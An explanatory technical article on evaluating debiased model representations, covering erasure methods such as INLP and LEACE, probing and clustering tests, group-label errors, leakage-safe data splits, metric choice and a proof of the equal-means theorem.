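# Testing whether demographic groups remain separable in debiased model representations

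## What debiasing does to a representation, and what can remain

A language or image model turns each word, sentence or picture into a vector, a list of typically a few hundred to a few thousand numbers, called its representation or embedding. Debiasing, or concept erasure, means changing these representations so that nobody can infer a demographic label such as gender or race from them. To check the result, evaluators mostly either train a classifier to predict the label from the altered vectors or run a clustering algorithm on the vectors and see whether the clusters match the demographic groups.

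### How the label gets into the vectors

Word embeddings are the simplest case. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) studies vectors of 300 numbers that word2vec learned from Google News articles, using only which words occur near each other. Words with similar meanings have vectors that are close together, and differences between vectors represent relations, so "man" minus "woman" roughly equals "king" minus "queen". It also roughly equals "computer programmer" minus "homemaker". Word2vec learned the gender association of "homemaker" from the words that appear near it in the articles, without anyone labeling the word with a gender.

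Gender and race are protected attributes, which *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) defines as factors that a decision about a person should not take into account. Leaving the attribute out of the input doesn't keep it out of the vectors, because other features correlate with it. Elazar and Goldberg trained a small network to judge whether tweets were positive or negative. Both racial groups were equally common among the positive and negative tweets, so race didn't help with the task. A separate classifier trained on the network's vectors still predicted race correctly 64.5% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. On vectors from DeepMoji, an encoder trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict emoji, the accuracy was 84.7%. These results probably overstate slightly how well race can be predicted, because the procedure that assigned the race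 labels also used the author's wording, and Elazar and Goldberg call the dataset an extreme case.

Current language models produce a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer, so an evaluator has to choose what to test, usually the last token's vector or the average over all tokens. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave hospital notes to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, kept the recorded race field out of the prompt, and trained a linear classifier to choose among five equally common race groups, for which chance accuracy is 20%. The classifier reached about 23% on the last token's vector and about 32% on the average. They then trained the model to hide race in the last token's vector, which lowered accuracy on that vector to 20.3% but left accuracy on the average at about 32%. A claim to have debiased a model therefore needs to specify which vector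 it covers.

Résumé experiments give some idea of which clues reveal a candidate's group. *Tracing the Latent Threads* calls these clues proxy cues and lists language, culture and geography. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), language models recovered gender and ethnicity from anonymised résumés with such markers planted in them. They inferred ethnicity mainly from the languages a candidate listed, and gender from hobbies and extracurricular activities. Even with the language fields held constant, the models in *Beyond the Name* (2026) recovered the target group at a rate of 0.757. Both experiments examined the models' answers rather than their vectors, but a model can hardly name a candidate's group without encoding something about it.

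### How debiasing works

The oldest approach deletes a direction that a person has chosen. Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten word pairs such as she/he and woman/man, computed the differences, and extracted the main axis $g$ of those differences. They then removed the component along $g$ from each gender-neutral word's vector $w$, leaving $w - (w \cdot g)g$, and rescaled the result to length one. A second step adjusts pairs like "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that a neutral word such as "babysit" is equally far from both. The weak point is the choice of axis. Gender also affects how close neutral words are to each other ("receptionist" is closer to "softball" than to "football"), and Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2019 that, in word embeddings, the part of this pattern that lies off the axis survives.

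In adversarial training, a second network determines what gets removed. This network, the adversary, tries to predict the attribute from the vector while the encoder, the part of the model that produces the vector, is still learning its task. The training procedure flips the sign of the adversary's error signal before it reaches the encoder, so each update to the encoder makes the attribute harder for the adversary to predict. Elazar and Goldberg reduced their adversary's accuracy to 49.0%, which looks like complete removal. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same tweets. It reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training, so the encoder had only learned to hide the attribute from the adversary it was trained against.

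Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) returns to deleting directions but finds them in the data. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) train a linear classifier to predict the attribute, delete from every vector the component that the classifier relied on, train another classifier on what is left, and repeat until no new classifier beats guessing the majority group. On word vectors, ten rounds brought a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender down to 54.4%. Deleting ten hand-picked directions, the differences between pairs like she and he, left it at 80.7%, so INLP's advantage doesn't come simply from deleting more. Ravfogel and colleagues estimate that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions in these embeddings, most of which a person wouldn't think to list.

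In a single calculation, LEACE (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in all directions, deletes the directions that correlate with the label, and undoes the rescaling. Every group then has the same average vector, which Belrose and colleagues prove is necessary and sufficient to stop linear predictors from using the vectors to predict the label. No other affine edit with that effect moves the vectors less in mean squared distance. To erase part of speech (18 categories) from the vectors of the language model BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 in twenty rounds, and a classifier could still predict part of speech better than by always guessing the most common category.

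All of these methods except adversarial training target only linear predictors, so a nonlinear classifier may still recover the attribute. Nonlinear erasers try to remove any statistical dependence between the vector and the attribute. One of them, Obliviator, trains a network to reduce a kernel-based measure of dependence that, for suitable kernels, is zero only when the two are independent (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026, *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*). Other terms in its objective protect the remaining content. In the paper's main comparisons on BERT, the best earlier method still left the attribute predictable at 8 to 14 points above chance.

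*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) trains an encoder to turn the vector into a code, and a decoder to rebuild the original vector from the code plus the true attribute label. Because the decoder is given the label, the code doesn't have to contain it, and a penalty discourages the encoder from including it. On BERT vectors of short biographies, classifiers could then predict gender with only about 56% accuracy, roughly chance in that dataset, but could still predict profession with about 74% accuracy. At the same level of erasure, supervised Obliviator kept profession accuracy at about 61%. The guarantee in Simai et al. is harder to rely on, because it requires perfect reconstruction, exact independence between code and label, and everything else in the vector to be unrelated to the attribute. That last condition can't strictly hold for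 biographies in which some professions are mostly female.

### A drawing of what can remain

Deleting one axis that separates two groups can leave them separable along another. Suppose the points representing women and men form two clouds on a plane, centred at (2, 1) and (−2, −1), with every point within half a unit of its cloud's centre. Deleting the horizontal axis projects the points onto the vertical axis, where the women's lie between 0.5 and 1.5 and the men's between −1.5 and −0.5. A cut at zero still separates the two groups without error.

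The eraser removed the larger of the two differences, but the groups can still be told apart. Removing the diagonal direction that joins the two group centres would have worked here, provided the groups' point clouds have the same shape. A real representation has hundreds of axes, and there we have to estimate the right direction from data.

### Probes, separability, guardedness and k-means

A probe is a classifier that an evaluator trains to predict some property from a model's representations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the general method, which came out of research on what linguistic information models contain. Here the property is the protected attribute, and the evaluator freezes the representations first so that training changes only the probe. A linear probe, such as the cut at zero in the drawing, compares a weighted sum of the vector's numbers with a threshold.

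Two groups are strictly linearly separable if a hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) can divide them with all of one group on one side and all of the other on the opposite side. This is a poor test of debiasing, partly because a single stray item can make two otherwise separable groups inseparable. Also, when there are fewer items than about twice the number of dimensions, a hyperplane can nearly always separate them in high dimensions even if their labels are random. For BERT's 768-dimensional representations, that limit is roughly 1,500 items.

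Most papers use "separable" loosely, to describe how well a linear probe predicts the group on items it has not seen, so separability is a matter of degree. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) models the groups as two bell-shaped clouds of equal shape, with $s$ the distance between their centres in units of the clouds' spread. The best possible AUROC (the chance that a score ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other) is then $\Phi(s/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 0.5 for identical centres, 0.76 for $s = 1$ and 0.92 for $s = 2$.

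The probe's score also depends on the test sentences, so separability in the loose sense is a property of both the vectors and the test set. Hai and Li describe an auditor whose probe scores 1.0 on sentence pairs that differ only in "he" and "she". On the same model, the probe scores 0.70 when about seven in ten sentences mention no demographic attribute.

Linear erasers aim for linear guardedness. Ravfogel and colleagues defined it by accuracy, requiring that no linear classifier beat always guessing the majority group. Belrose and colleagues define it by loss, the penalty that training minimises. They require that no linear predictor have a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss, including the cross-entropy used in logistic regression. LEACE's guarantee now uses the loss-based definition, which a representation can meet while failing the accuracy-based one.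 Suppose all the men are at 0 on a line, half the women are at −2 and half are at +2. The two groups have the same average, so gender is guarded under the loss-based definition, but a cut at +1 classifies 75% of a balanced set correctly.

K-means clustering uses no group labels. The evaluator chooses the number of clusters, normally two for two groups, and the algorithm starts from two provisional centres. It assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. The evaluator then compares the clusters with the groups. On the drawing, k-means would separate men and women both before and after the deletion. But k-means splits points by their largest differences. If the same words also fell into two topics ten units apart on a third axis, it would split them by topic, while a probe would still detect gender.

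### Encoding, use and harm

It is easy to confuse three questions about a debiased model: whether its vectors encode the demographic attribute, whether the model uses it, and whether that use harms anyone. Probes and clustering address only the first. A vector can carry information that no later computation uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes such information as left over from earlier processing.

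Testing whether a model uses information requires changing the model and observing its behaviour. When Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from BERT one layer at a time, the model's word predictions suffered most at layer 11, although linear probes read part of speech best from earlier layers. Information evidently doesn't always matter most where it is easiest to read. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, switched off selected internal features of Gemma-2-9B. This reduced the model's race and gender stereotyping of professions but left it as good as before at matching names to groups, so a probe for race might well have scored the same before and after.

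Sometimes a model clearly uses the attribute. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models screen job candidates and found gaps in interview rates of up to 12% between racial or gender groups. Some of these gaps appeared with résumés where the only clue to race was a college affiliation. Shifting the models' internal vectors to a neutral midpoint along race and gender directions reduced the gaps to below 2.5% in every case.

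Harm has to be judged by outcomes, which can be unexpected. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that changing the race or gender signalled in a résumé altered how models ranked it, but that edits with no demographic content could affect retrieval models about as much. Some apparent discrimination may therefore be a general sensitivity to small edits. The gaps that Karvonen and Marks measured consistently favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Probe accuracy, however high, would not have shown which groups were favoured.

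## Choosing the items and the group labels

Before training a probe or running k-means, an evaluator has to pick the words, texts or images to test and find a group label for each one. Usually someone has inferred these labels from names, pronouns, dialect or photographs or, for ordinary words, from the embedding itself, and few are self-reported. Mistakes in the inferred labels affect the score.

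### The 2019 study of debiased word embeddings

*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) set the pattern for these tests on word embeddings. It tested two embeddings whose developers had reported large reductions in gender bias. Bolukbasi and colleagues made the first, Hard-Debiased, by deleting the gender axis from the word2vec embedding. Zhao and colleagues (2018) trained the second, GN-GloVe, from scratch with an objective that pushes gender information into the last coordinate of each vector, which users can then drop. For comparison, Gonen and Goldberg used the original word2vec vectors and ordinary GloVe vectors trained on the same corpus as GN-GloVe.

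"Lipstick on a Pig" (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) started from the 50,000 most frequent words and phrases and dropped any that contained capital letters, digits or punctuation or were longer than 20 characters. It also dropped words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother" and "queen", using the lists that came with each debiasing method. That left 26,189 words for Hard-Debiased and 47,698 for GN-GloVe.

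The labels came from the vectors as they were before debiasing. For each word $w$, Gonen and Goldberg computed

$$b(w) = \vec{w} \cdot (\vec{he} - \vec{she}).$$

A positive value means the word is male-biased, a negative value means it is female-biased, and the magnitude is the strength of the bias. The tests then check whether the sign can still be recovered from the debiased vectors alone.

For its clustering test, "Lipstick on a Pig" (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words and ran k-means with two clusters. For its classification test, it took 2,500 words from each side, trained a support vector machine (SVM) on a random 1,000 and tested it on the other 4,000. The SVM was nonlinear, using an RBF kernel to classify each word by its distance from training examples. After debiasing, "nurse" is no longer closer to explicitly feminine words,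 but it may still be close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". The paper therefore also measured the share of each word's nearest neighbours that were male-biased before debiasing, and correlated that share with the word's original bias.

| Test | Hard-Debiased, before | Hard-Debiased, after | GN-GloVe, before | GN-GloVe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means accuracy, 1,000 words | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
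| SVM accuracy, 4,000 test words | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Neighbour correlation | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Neighbour correlation, professions only | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

Guessing would give about 50% in the first two rows, so both embeddings fail badly. Which embedding is worse depends on the test. K-means separates the groups better in Hard-Debiased, while the SVM does better on GN-GloVe by almost eight points. The tests use different word sets, and k-means, unlike the SVM, doesn't use the labels. Ranking debiasing methods by one of these tests will probably give a different order than ranking them by the other.

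Gonen and Goldberg also reran three association tests from Caliskan and colleagues (2017), which measure whether female names lie closer to one set of words and male names to another. They used names to represent gender in all three tests because the debiasing methods handle explicit words such as "girl" well. All three stereotypes remained in both embeddings. The p-values for Hard-Debiased were 0 for family versus career words, 0.00016 for arts versus mathematics and 0.0467 for arts versus science; for GN-GloVe they were 0.000077, 0.00031 and 0.0064. A low p-value means only that an association is unlikely to be an accident of how the words were grouped. Without corresponding figures from before debiasing, these tests don't show how much the associations weakened.

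### What a label taken from the old bias means

The most female-biased words in Hard-Debiased include "petite", "bra" and "sassy", and the most male-biased include "rookie", "burly" and "hero". Most of these words are stereotyped or common in texts about one sex but not gendered by definition, although "mums" got through the filter. The group labels therefore reflect each word's associations in the original vectors rather than any person's gender, and a high score means that words with male associations are still distinguishable from words with female associations.

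The 92.5% figure also applies only to words with extreme projections. The clustering test covers about 4% of the Hard-Debiased vocabulary and the SVM test about 19%. Leaving out words with projections near zero is reasonable, because their signs are nearly arbitrary and no test could be expected to recover them. An evaluator who copies the design should state the cutoff and preferably report the score at several cutoffs.

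The near-perfect scores before debiasing are partly circular. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the original vector's numbers, so a hyperplane separates the original groups without error by construction. Debiasing removes most of this shortcut, though a little of the labelling direction may survive because the axis that Bolukbasi and colleagues deleted is close to "he" minus "she" but not identical. Any separation the SVM finds in the debiased vectors must therefore come mainly from some other pattern that was correlated with the deleted one.

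Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*, doubt that this pattern has to be gender. They defend bias metrics based on cosine similarity to gendered words and propose one of their own, SAME, so they have a stake in whether Gonen and Goldberg's results discredit such metrics. They suggest that the debiasing may not have been thorough, or that removing bias relative to one list of word pairs doesn't guarantee removing it relative to others. Their more serious suggestion is that the groups may reflect relations unrelated to gender, such as types of occupation that happen to line up with stereotypes.

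The word lists give some support to the idea that clustering may separate words by topic rather than gender. The male-biased words in Hard-Debiased include "rookie", "training_camp", "journeyman", "teammates" and "knee_surgery", which seem to come from sports coverage in Google News. Clusters that separated sports words from clothing and family words would match the gender labels well, and removing a gender axis would do little to prevent that separation.

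Gonen and Goldberg had partly answered this two years earlier. They call analogies and closeness to words like "he" and "she" mere "party tricks", and see the danger in links between implicitly gendered terms. Suppose a résumé classifier learns from past hiring decisions to favour certain stereotypically male terms. It will extend that preference to other such terms if their vectors are close together, and the effect on a rejected applicant is the same whether they are close because of gender or because of sport.

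That argument holds, so the topic explanation doesn't make the debiased embeddings safe. But Schröder and colleagues are right that 92.5% doesn't measure the amount of gender information. The 2019 position, taken to its limit, would also rule out any embedding that distinguishes football from needlework, and an embedding without that distinction would be of little use.

Associations that act as proxies for group membership need to be separated from those that reflect plain meaning. In *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019) describe proxies as associations that are predictive mainly because they correlate with a protected attribute. In word2vec, "hostess" is closer to "volleyball" than to "cornerback", while "cab driver" is the reverse, and nothing about either job explains this. But "volunteer" is closer to "volunteers" than to "recruits" because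 of what the words mean. Swinger and colleagues checked 2,713 such combinations in the undebiased word2vec vectors and found that 99% matched the name groups the words had come from. They call these only potential indirect biases because the count also includes associations explained by plain meaning.

An evaluator can control for topic by testing only occupations, or by pairing each male-biased word with a female-biased word from the same field. Gonen and Goldberg's correlations for professions remain high, but they control for topic only partly, because professions also fall into types, such as care work and sport. A second control is to label words by a direction unrelated to gender, delete that direction, and see how well k-means recovers the labels. If it recovers them about as well as it recovers gender labels after debiasing, the gender score mostly reflects how little deleting one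 direction changes an embedding.

### Labels for people and their texts

With people there is a fact to get wrong. Suppose two groups are equally large and a share $e$ of the labels in each is flipped at random. A probe that would be right with probability $a$ against the true labels then has a measured accuracy of

$$a_{\text{measured}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1 - 2e)\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

If 5% of the group labels are wrong at random, a probe with a true accuracy of 70% will appear to have an accuracy of 68%. If 30% are wrong, it will appear to have 58%, and noisy training labels may weaken the probe further. Random errors therefore make a debiased model appear to encode less group information than it does. Errors that depend on the text can instead raise the measured accuracy, because the probe can learn to reproduce them.

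Names are the most common source of group labels. Most tools look up the share of people with a given name who were women, or who belonged to a given race, in a reference population. Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, compared such guesses with what 19,924 social scientists reported about themselves. The most popular gender tool, genderize.io, was wrong for 4.6% of them overall, but it erred 3.5 times as often for women as for men, and it was wrong for 43% of Chinese women. Part of the cause is that different Chinese names can have the same spelling in Latin letters. For example, the masculine name 张伟 and the feminine name 张薇 both become "Zhang Wei".

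Race is harder to infer from names, and the best of four tools was wrong for 14% of respondents even when Lockhart and colleagues counted partly correct answers as correct. The error rate was below 10% for White, Chinese and Korean scholars and between 55% and 80% for Black, Filipino, and Middle Eastern and North African scholars. A probe for race tested against name-based labels may therefore detect little simply because many of the labels are wrong.

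Keeping only the names the tool labels with high confidence avoids the systematic error of guessing the likelier group for ambiguous names, but it introduces selection bias, as Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) point out in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*. *Performance of name-to-gender inference*, a comparison of three commercial tools, confirms this selection bias. Confidence thresholds reduced mistakes among the remaining names but disproportionately excluded people from Asian countries. Filtering can also skew a separability test, since the remaining names are the most clearly gendered and so probably the easiest to separate.

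Names are still a reasonable label for testing whether a model's vectors reflect the impression a name gives an employer, but a poor one for testing whether the vectors reveal how a person identifies. If the items are names rather than people, birth records supply the proportion of each group among people with a given name, so a name such as "Leslie" doesn't have to be assigned to one group. Swinger and colleagues used such proportions. They first removed names such as "May" and "Virginia", whose vectors mostly reflect other meanings, and then sorted the rest into twelve clusters. In the debiased word2vec embedding, the clusters still ranged from 5% to 99% female, although only two were at least 95% one sex, compared with four before debiasing.

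Biographies offer a better clue to gender than names do. For *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 online biographies in 28 occupations and inferred gender from the pronouns. People often write their own biographies in the third person, so the pronoun is probably the one they chose, though the researchers can't be sure who wrote each text. The main risk is leaving the label in the input, because a probe then only has to detect a word like "she". De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore also made a version without first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs". They didn't remove words like "husband", so the scrubbed text sometimes still reveals gender. An evaluator has to report which version the encoder received.

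For race, the usual benchmark relies on dialect. In *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) matched 59.2 million tweets with location data to the racial make-up of the census areas they came from, which typically have 600 to 3,000 people. They then fitted a model linking each demographic group to a vocabulary, and collected users whose language was at least 80% African-American-associated or white-associated according to the model. They describe the census figures as a rough proxy and note that not all African Americans speak African-American English and not all its speakers are African American.

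Because the labels depend partly on wording, high accuracy is almost guaranteed before debiasing, and low accuracy afterwards may mean that the eraser removed dialect while other clues to race remain. The benchmark is still standard in 2026. Simai and colleagues use it alongside the biographies and state that its race labels are proxies for dialect. The groups are equal in size in Elazar and Goldberg's data, but 63% of the examples in Simai and colleagues' sentiment version are Standard American English, so the same accuracy means different things in the two papers.

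When annotators work from photographs, their labels record how a person appears to a stranger. Elazar and Goldberg's second dataset, PAN16, has gender labels that annotators assigned from Twitter users' names and photographs, discarding unclear cases. Like keeping only confidently classified names, this removes the people whose group is hardest to tell. Face image datasets labelled by onlookers also have the weakness of recording appearance. Automatic labelling can add uneven accuracy across groups. Lockhart and colleagues cite earlier work in which tools that classify gender from faces were least accurate for dark-skinned women.

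Official records can also be wrong, since a field marked "race" may contain a clerk's or an algorithm's guess. *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* cites a study of datasets from 24 US states and Puerto Rico in which over 80% of people who called themselves American Indian or Alaska Native were misclassified. Self-report is the best source where it exists. Gautam and colleagues argue that without it nobody can estimate the error rate, because rates measured in one population don't apply to another.

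### What two labels leave out

Nearly all these datasets use two gender labels. Elazar and Goldberg defend this as a useful approximation, since many real decisions still depend on binary categories. The approximation fails for non-binary people. In *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities in the Computer Science coauthorship network* (2025), a name-based tool was 98% accurate for faculty who had reported being men or women. The labelling procedure built on it misclassified all 15 faculty who had reported being non-binary. Human coders had labelled three of the 15 correctly, but the procedure used the name first.

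A probe trained on two gender labels assigns everyone to one of them, so even if its accuracy is at chance, the vectors may still encode whether someone is non-binary. A test of Black against white language has the same limitation. Blodgett and colleagues kept only users with less than 5% Hispanic- or Asian-associated language, so a probe on their data can't show whether a model encodes information about Hispanic or Asian users.

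The choice of items can also hide a group. Swinger and colleagues found no cluster of Asian-American first names, however many clusters they allowed, but one appeared when they switched to surnames. Names can also reflect age, because they go in and out of fashion. The average birth year for their word2vec name clusters ranged from 1968 to 1993. If the women's names on a test list are typical of an older generation than the men's, a probe for gender may be partly detecting age.

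### Keeping relatives out of the test data

A probe can score well by recognising near-copies of its training items, and a random split does not prevent this. Gonen and Goldberg split their 5,000 words at random, with a fifth of them for training. If the set included both a word and its plural, and one was in the test data, the other had a one-in-five chance of being in the training data. With the more usual 80% of items used for training, the chance would be four in five. Classifiers that rely on distance, like their SVM, benefit most from such near-copies.

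The problem is worse in PAN16, where roughly 170,000 tweets come from 436 users, nearly 400 each, and all of a user's tweets carry the same gender label. Elazar and Goldberg describe the size and balance of their training and test sets but don't mention separating them by user. If they split by tweet, almost every user was in both sets, and a classifier could learn to recognise users by their favourite topics and spellings and recall their gender. This may account for some of the 60.1% accuracy they report for gender before adversarial training.

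The number of people also limits precision. If 10,000 test tweets were independent, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% would be half a percentage point. If the classifier effectively makes one guess for each of the 436 users, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.25/436}$, or about 2.4 points.

De-Arteaga and colleagues took more care with the biographies. They treated two as duplicates if the first name, last name and occupation matched and the middle names didn't conflict. That still lets through a person who appears once as a professor and once as an author, or under two versions of a name. A few rules cover most such cases:

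- Give every item a family identifier before splitting: the stem for a word, the person for a tweet, biography or photograph, the template for a generated sentence. Put whole families on one side of the split. The Python library scikit-learn has a tool for this, GroupKFold.
- Search for near-duplicates across families, using the original text or the vectors from before debiasing, and merge the families they connect.
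- Keep sentence pairs that differ only in "he" and "she" together. Here a careless split can push the score down, because the test sentence's nearest relative in the training data has the opposite label.
- Check the balance after splitting. De-Arteaga and colleagues split within each occupation so that every combination of gender and occupation had enough test items.
- Leave the items used to fit the eraser out of the probe's test set. In Elazar and Goldberg's experiment, race was easier to predict on tweets that the adversarial training had not used.
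- Calculate the margin of error by resampling families, not single items.

Repeated items also distort k-means, even though it has no training set, because each copy moves a cluster's centre closer to that item. When Swinger and colleagues sampled names in proportion to how many people had them, they could get a cluster made up entirely of people called Michael. Counting each name once avoids this, but it makes the list more than half female because girls' names are more varied. The evaluator then has to balance the groups again.

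## Training and scoring a linear probe

A linear probe needs four separate sets of items, with families of related items kept together. The evaluator then works in this order:

1. Fit the debiasing method on the first set and apply it, unchanged, to the vectors in the other three.
2. Train a new probe on the debiased vectors in the second set.
3. Compare settings, such as the penalty on large weights, on the third set.
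4. Score the chosen probe once on the fourth set.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, used this scheme on vectors that image models produced for face photographs and chest X-rays. They ran the whole procedure five times, each time holding out a different fifth of the people for scoring. In each round they fitted the eraser on about 58% of the data, trained the probe on about 14%, and used less than 2% to choose between probes.

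### Keeping the debiaser away from the probe's data

Debiasing the whole dataset before splitting it can push the probe's score below chance. Suppose an evaluator fits LEACE on a whole dataset and then splits it 80/20, with the same mix of women and men in both parts. LEACE makes the two groups' averages identical over the whole dataset, so if the women's average is slightly to the left of the men's in the training part, it must be to the right in the test part, and four times as far. The probe learns the training difference and therefore tends to get the test items wrong.

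Brain-imaging researchers had a similar problem when removing nuisance variables from scans. In *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, removing such a variable from the whole dataset gave below-chance accuracy in some realistic scenarios. Removing it separately within each training fold fixed this. *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice* compares the two approaches for predicting sex from brain scans after removing brain size and age, and finds that removal within folds gives a better estimate of performance on new data. Both studies predicted a different variable from those they removed, so they are only an analogy, but an evaluator whose gender probe scores 45% should check the split before reporting success.

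Sometimes the debiaser has to be fitted on the items being scored, for instance when an organisation will release one fixed set of vectors. He and colleagues also tested this case by fitting the debiaser on the vectors to be released, including the test items, but not on the probe's training data.

### Why the probe has to be new

A probe trained before debiasing can fail afterwards even if the groups are still easy to tell apart. In the earlier drawing of two point clouds, a probe that relied on the horizontal axis gives every point the same score once the eraser deletes that axis. A new probe trained after the deletion uses the vertical difference to classify every point correctly.

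The same thing happens with real vectors. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, trained a classifier to predict gender from vectors of face photographs, then deleted one direction that it relied on. A classifier using only that direction could then only have guessed. A newly trained probe was still right 92.86% of the time, compared with 94.66% before the deletion.

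Machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model forget part of its training data, offers another example. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) tests seven methods for making an image classifier forget one class. Several cut the model's own accuracy on that class to zero, but the model's output layer is in effect an old probe, and a new linear probe could still recognise the class well from the model's internal vectors. A new probe reached 45.1% even on a model retrained for comparison, so zero would have been the wrong target for the probe's accuracy.

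An old probe's score also depends on details of the eraser that don't affect how much information is left. Two erasers can delete the same direction but put the points in different places. Linear models retrained without a penalty make the same predictions from either set of vectors, but *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) shows that a model that keeps its old weights will typically make different predictions for each set.

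If a probe trained before erasure still scores high on the erased vectors, at least one linear classifier can still separate the groups. A low score is very little evidence that the groups are inseparable, because a newly trained probe might still separate them. Simai and colleagues trained every probe in their additional tests from scratch on the erased vectors, and a paper's results are hard to interpret if it doesn't say whether it did the same.

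### Choosing the classifier and its settings

Logistic regression is a better default than a linear SVM. It minimises cross-entropy, one of the losses that linear guardedness covers, and responds to any difference between the group averages. A linear SVM also minimises a convex loss, but it can miss a difference when one group is much larger. For example, suppose the two groups have bell-shaped distributions of equal spread, with nine men for every woman. With plenty of data, an SVM that weights all items equally gives everyone the same score until the group centres are about 1.7 standard deviations apart. At that distance, a good score would rank a random woman above a random man 88% of the time. Giving the groups equal total weight in training solves the problem, and He and colleagues did this for their logistic regressions.

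Most probes include regularisation, a penalty on large weights. If the penalty is too weak, the probe memorises its training items, and with few enough items it can fit even random labels. If it is too strong, the probe does little more than compare each vector with the raw difference between the group averages, so it misses information that appears only when correlated dimensions are weighed against each other. He and colleagues fixed the penalty in advance for the probes that predicted the sensitive attribute, but for the linear probes that predicted the permitted task, they tried three strengths and chose the one with the highest AUROC on validation data. An evaluator trying to show that an attribute is gone should tune the attribute probe at least as carefully as the task probe, because an untuned attribute probe makes the debiasing look more effective.

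The penalty also makes the scale of the vectors matter. Multiplying every vector by 0.01 removes no information, but it has the same effect on a penalised probe as making the penalty 10,000 times stronger. The usual remedy is to standardise each dimension to mean zero and variance one, using a mean and variance computed only from the probe's training items. Standardising before or after the removal step seems to matter less, at least in the brain-scan study, which found no difference.

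### Accuracy, balanced accuracy or AUROC

Accuracy is easy to understand but depends on group sizes. One of Simai and colleagues' probes predicted the race label of tweets with 64.1% accuracy. Always guessing the larger group would have been only a percentage point less accurate on their data.

Unequal group sizes can also hide leakage. Suppose again that there are nine men for every woman, and that the two groups are bell-shaped with centres one standard deviation apart. Always guessing "man" is right 90.0% of the time, and the best possible classifier is right 90.1% of the time. The AUROC is 0.76, the same as with groups of equal size, but anyone looking only at accuracy would conclude that the vectors reveal almost nothing.

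Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of women and men classified correctly. Always guessing the same group scores 50%, and in this example the best cut scores 69%. Balanced accuracy still depends on the probe's threshold, so the evaluator should either weight the groups equally in training or choose the threshold on the third set. AUROC needs no threshold, so it is the most convenient measure for comparing attributes of different frequency. However, AUROC can miss differences that don't affect the ranking. In the earlier example with the men at 0 and the women at −2 and +2, it is 0.5 although a single cut beats guessing. Reporting balanced accuracy alongside AUROC takes no extra effort and covers some of these cases.

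### The equal-means theorem

Linear erasers such as LEACE rely on a theorem about group averages. Let $X$ be a vector, $Z$ its group, and $\mu_z$ the average vector of group $z$. A linear probe computes a score $\eta(X) = b + WX$, and a loss $L(\eta, z)$ penalises scores that fit the true group badly. By the theorem, if $\mu_z$ is the same for every group, no linear probe has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss.

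The proof in *LEACE* takes only a few lines. For a convex loss, Jensen's inequality says that the average loss over a set of scores is at least the loss at the average score. Within group $z$, therefore,

$$\mathbb{E}[L(\eta(X), z) \mid Z = z] \;\ge\; L\big(\mathbb{E}[\eta(X) \mid Z = z],\, z\big) = L(b + W\mu_z,\, z).$$

The last step holds because the score is linear, so the average score equals the score of the average vector. If every $\mu_z$ equals $\mu$, the right-hand side is the loss from giving everyone the score $b + W\mu$. Averaging over the groups shows that the probe does no better than this constant guess, and so no better than the best constant guess.

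The converse also holds: if no linear probe can beat the best constant guess under cross-entropy, the averages must be equal. For two groups coded 0 and 1, let $p$ be the share of items in group 1. The best constant guess gives everyone the probability $p$. At that point the slope of the expected loss with respect to the probe's weights is

$$\mathbb{E}[(p - Z)X] = -p(1-p)(\mu_1 - \mu_0).$$

If the two groups' average representations differ, the slope of the loss at the constant guess isn't zero. Moving the weights a little in the direction $\mu_1 - \mu_0$ then lowers the loss, so a linear probe beats the constant guess.

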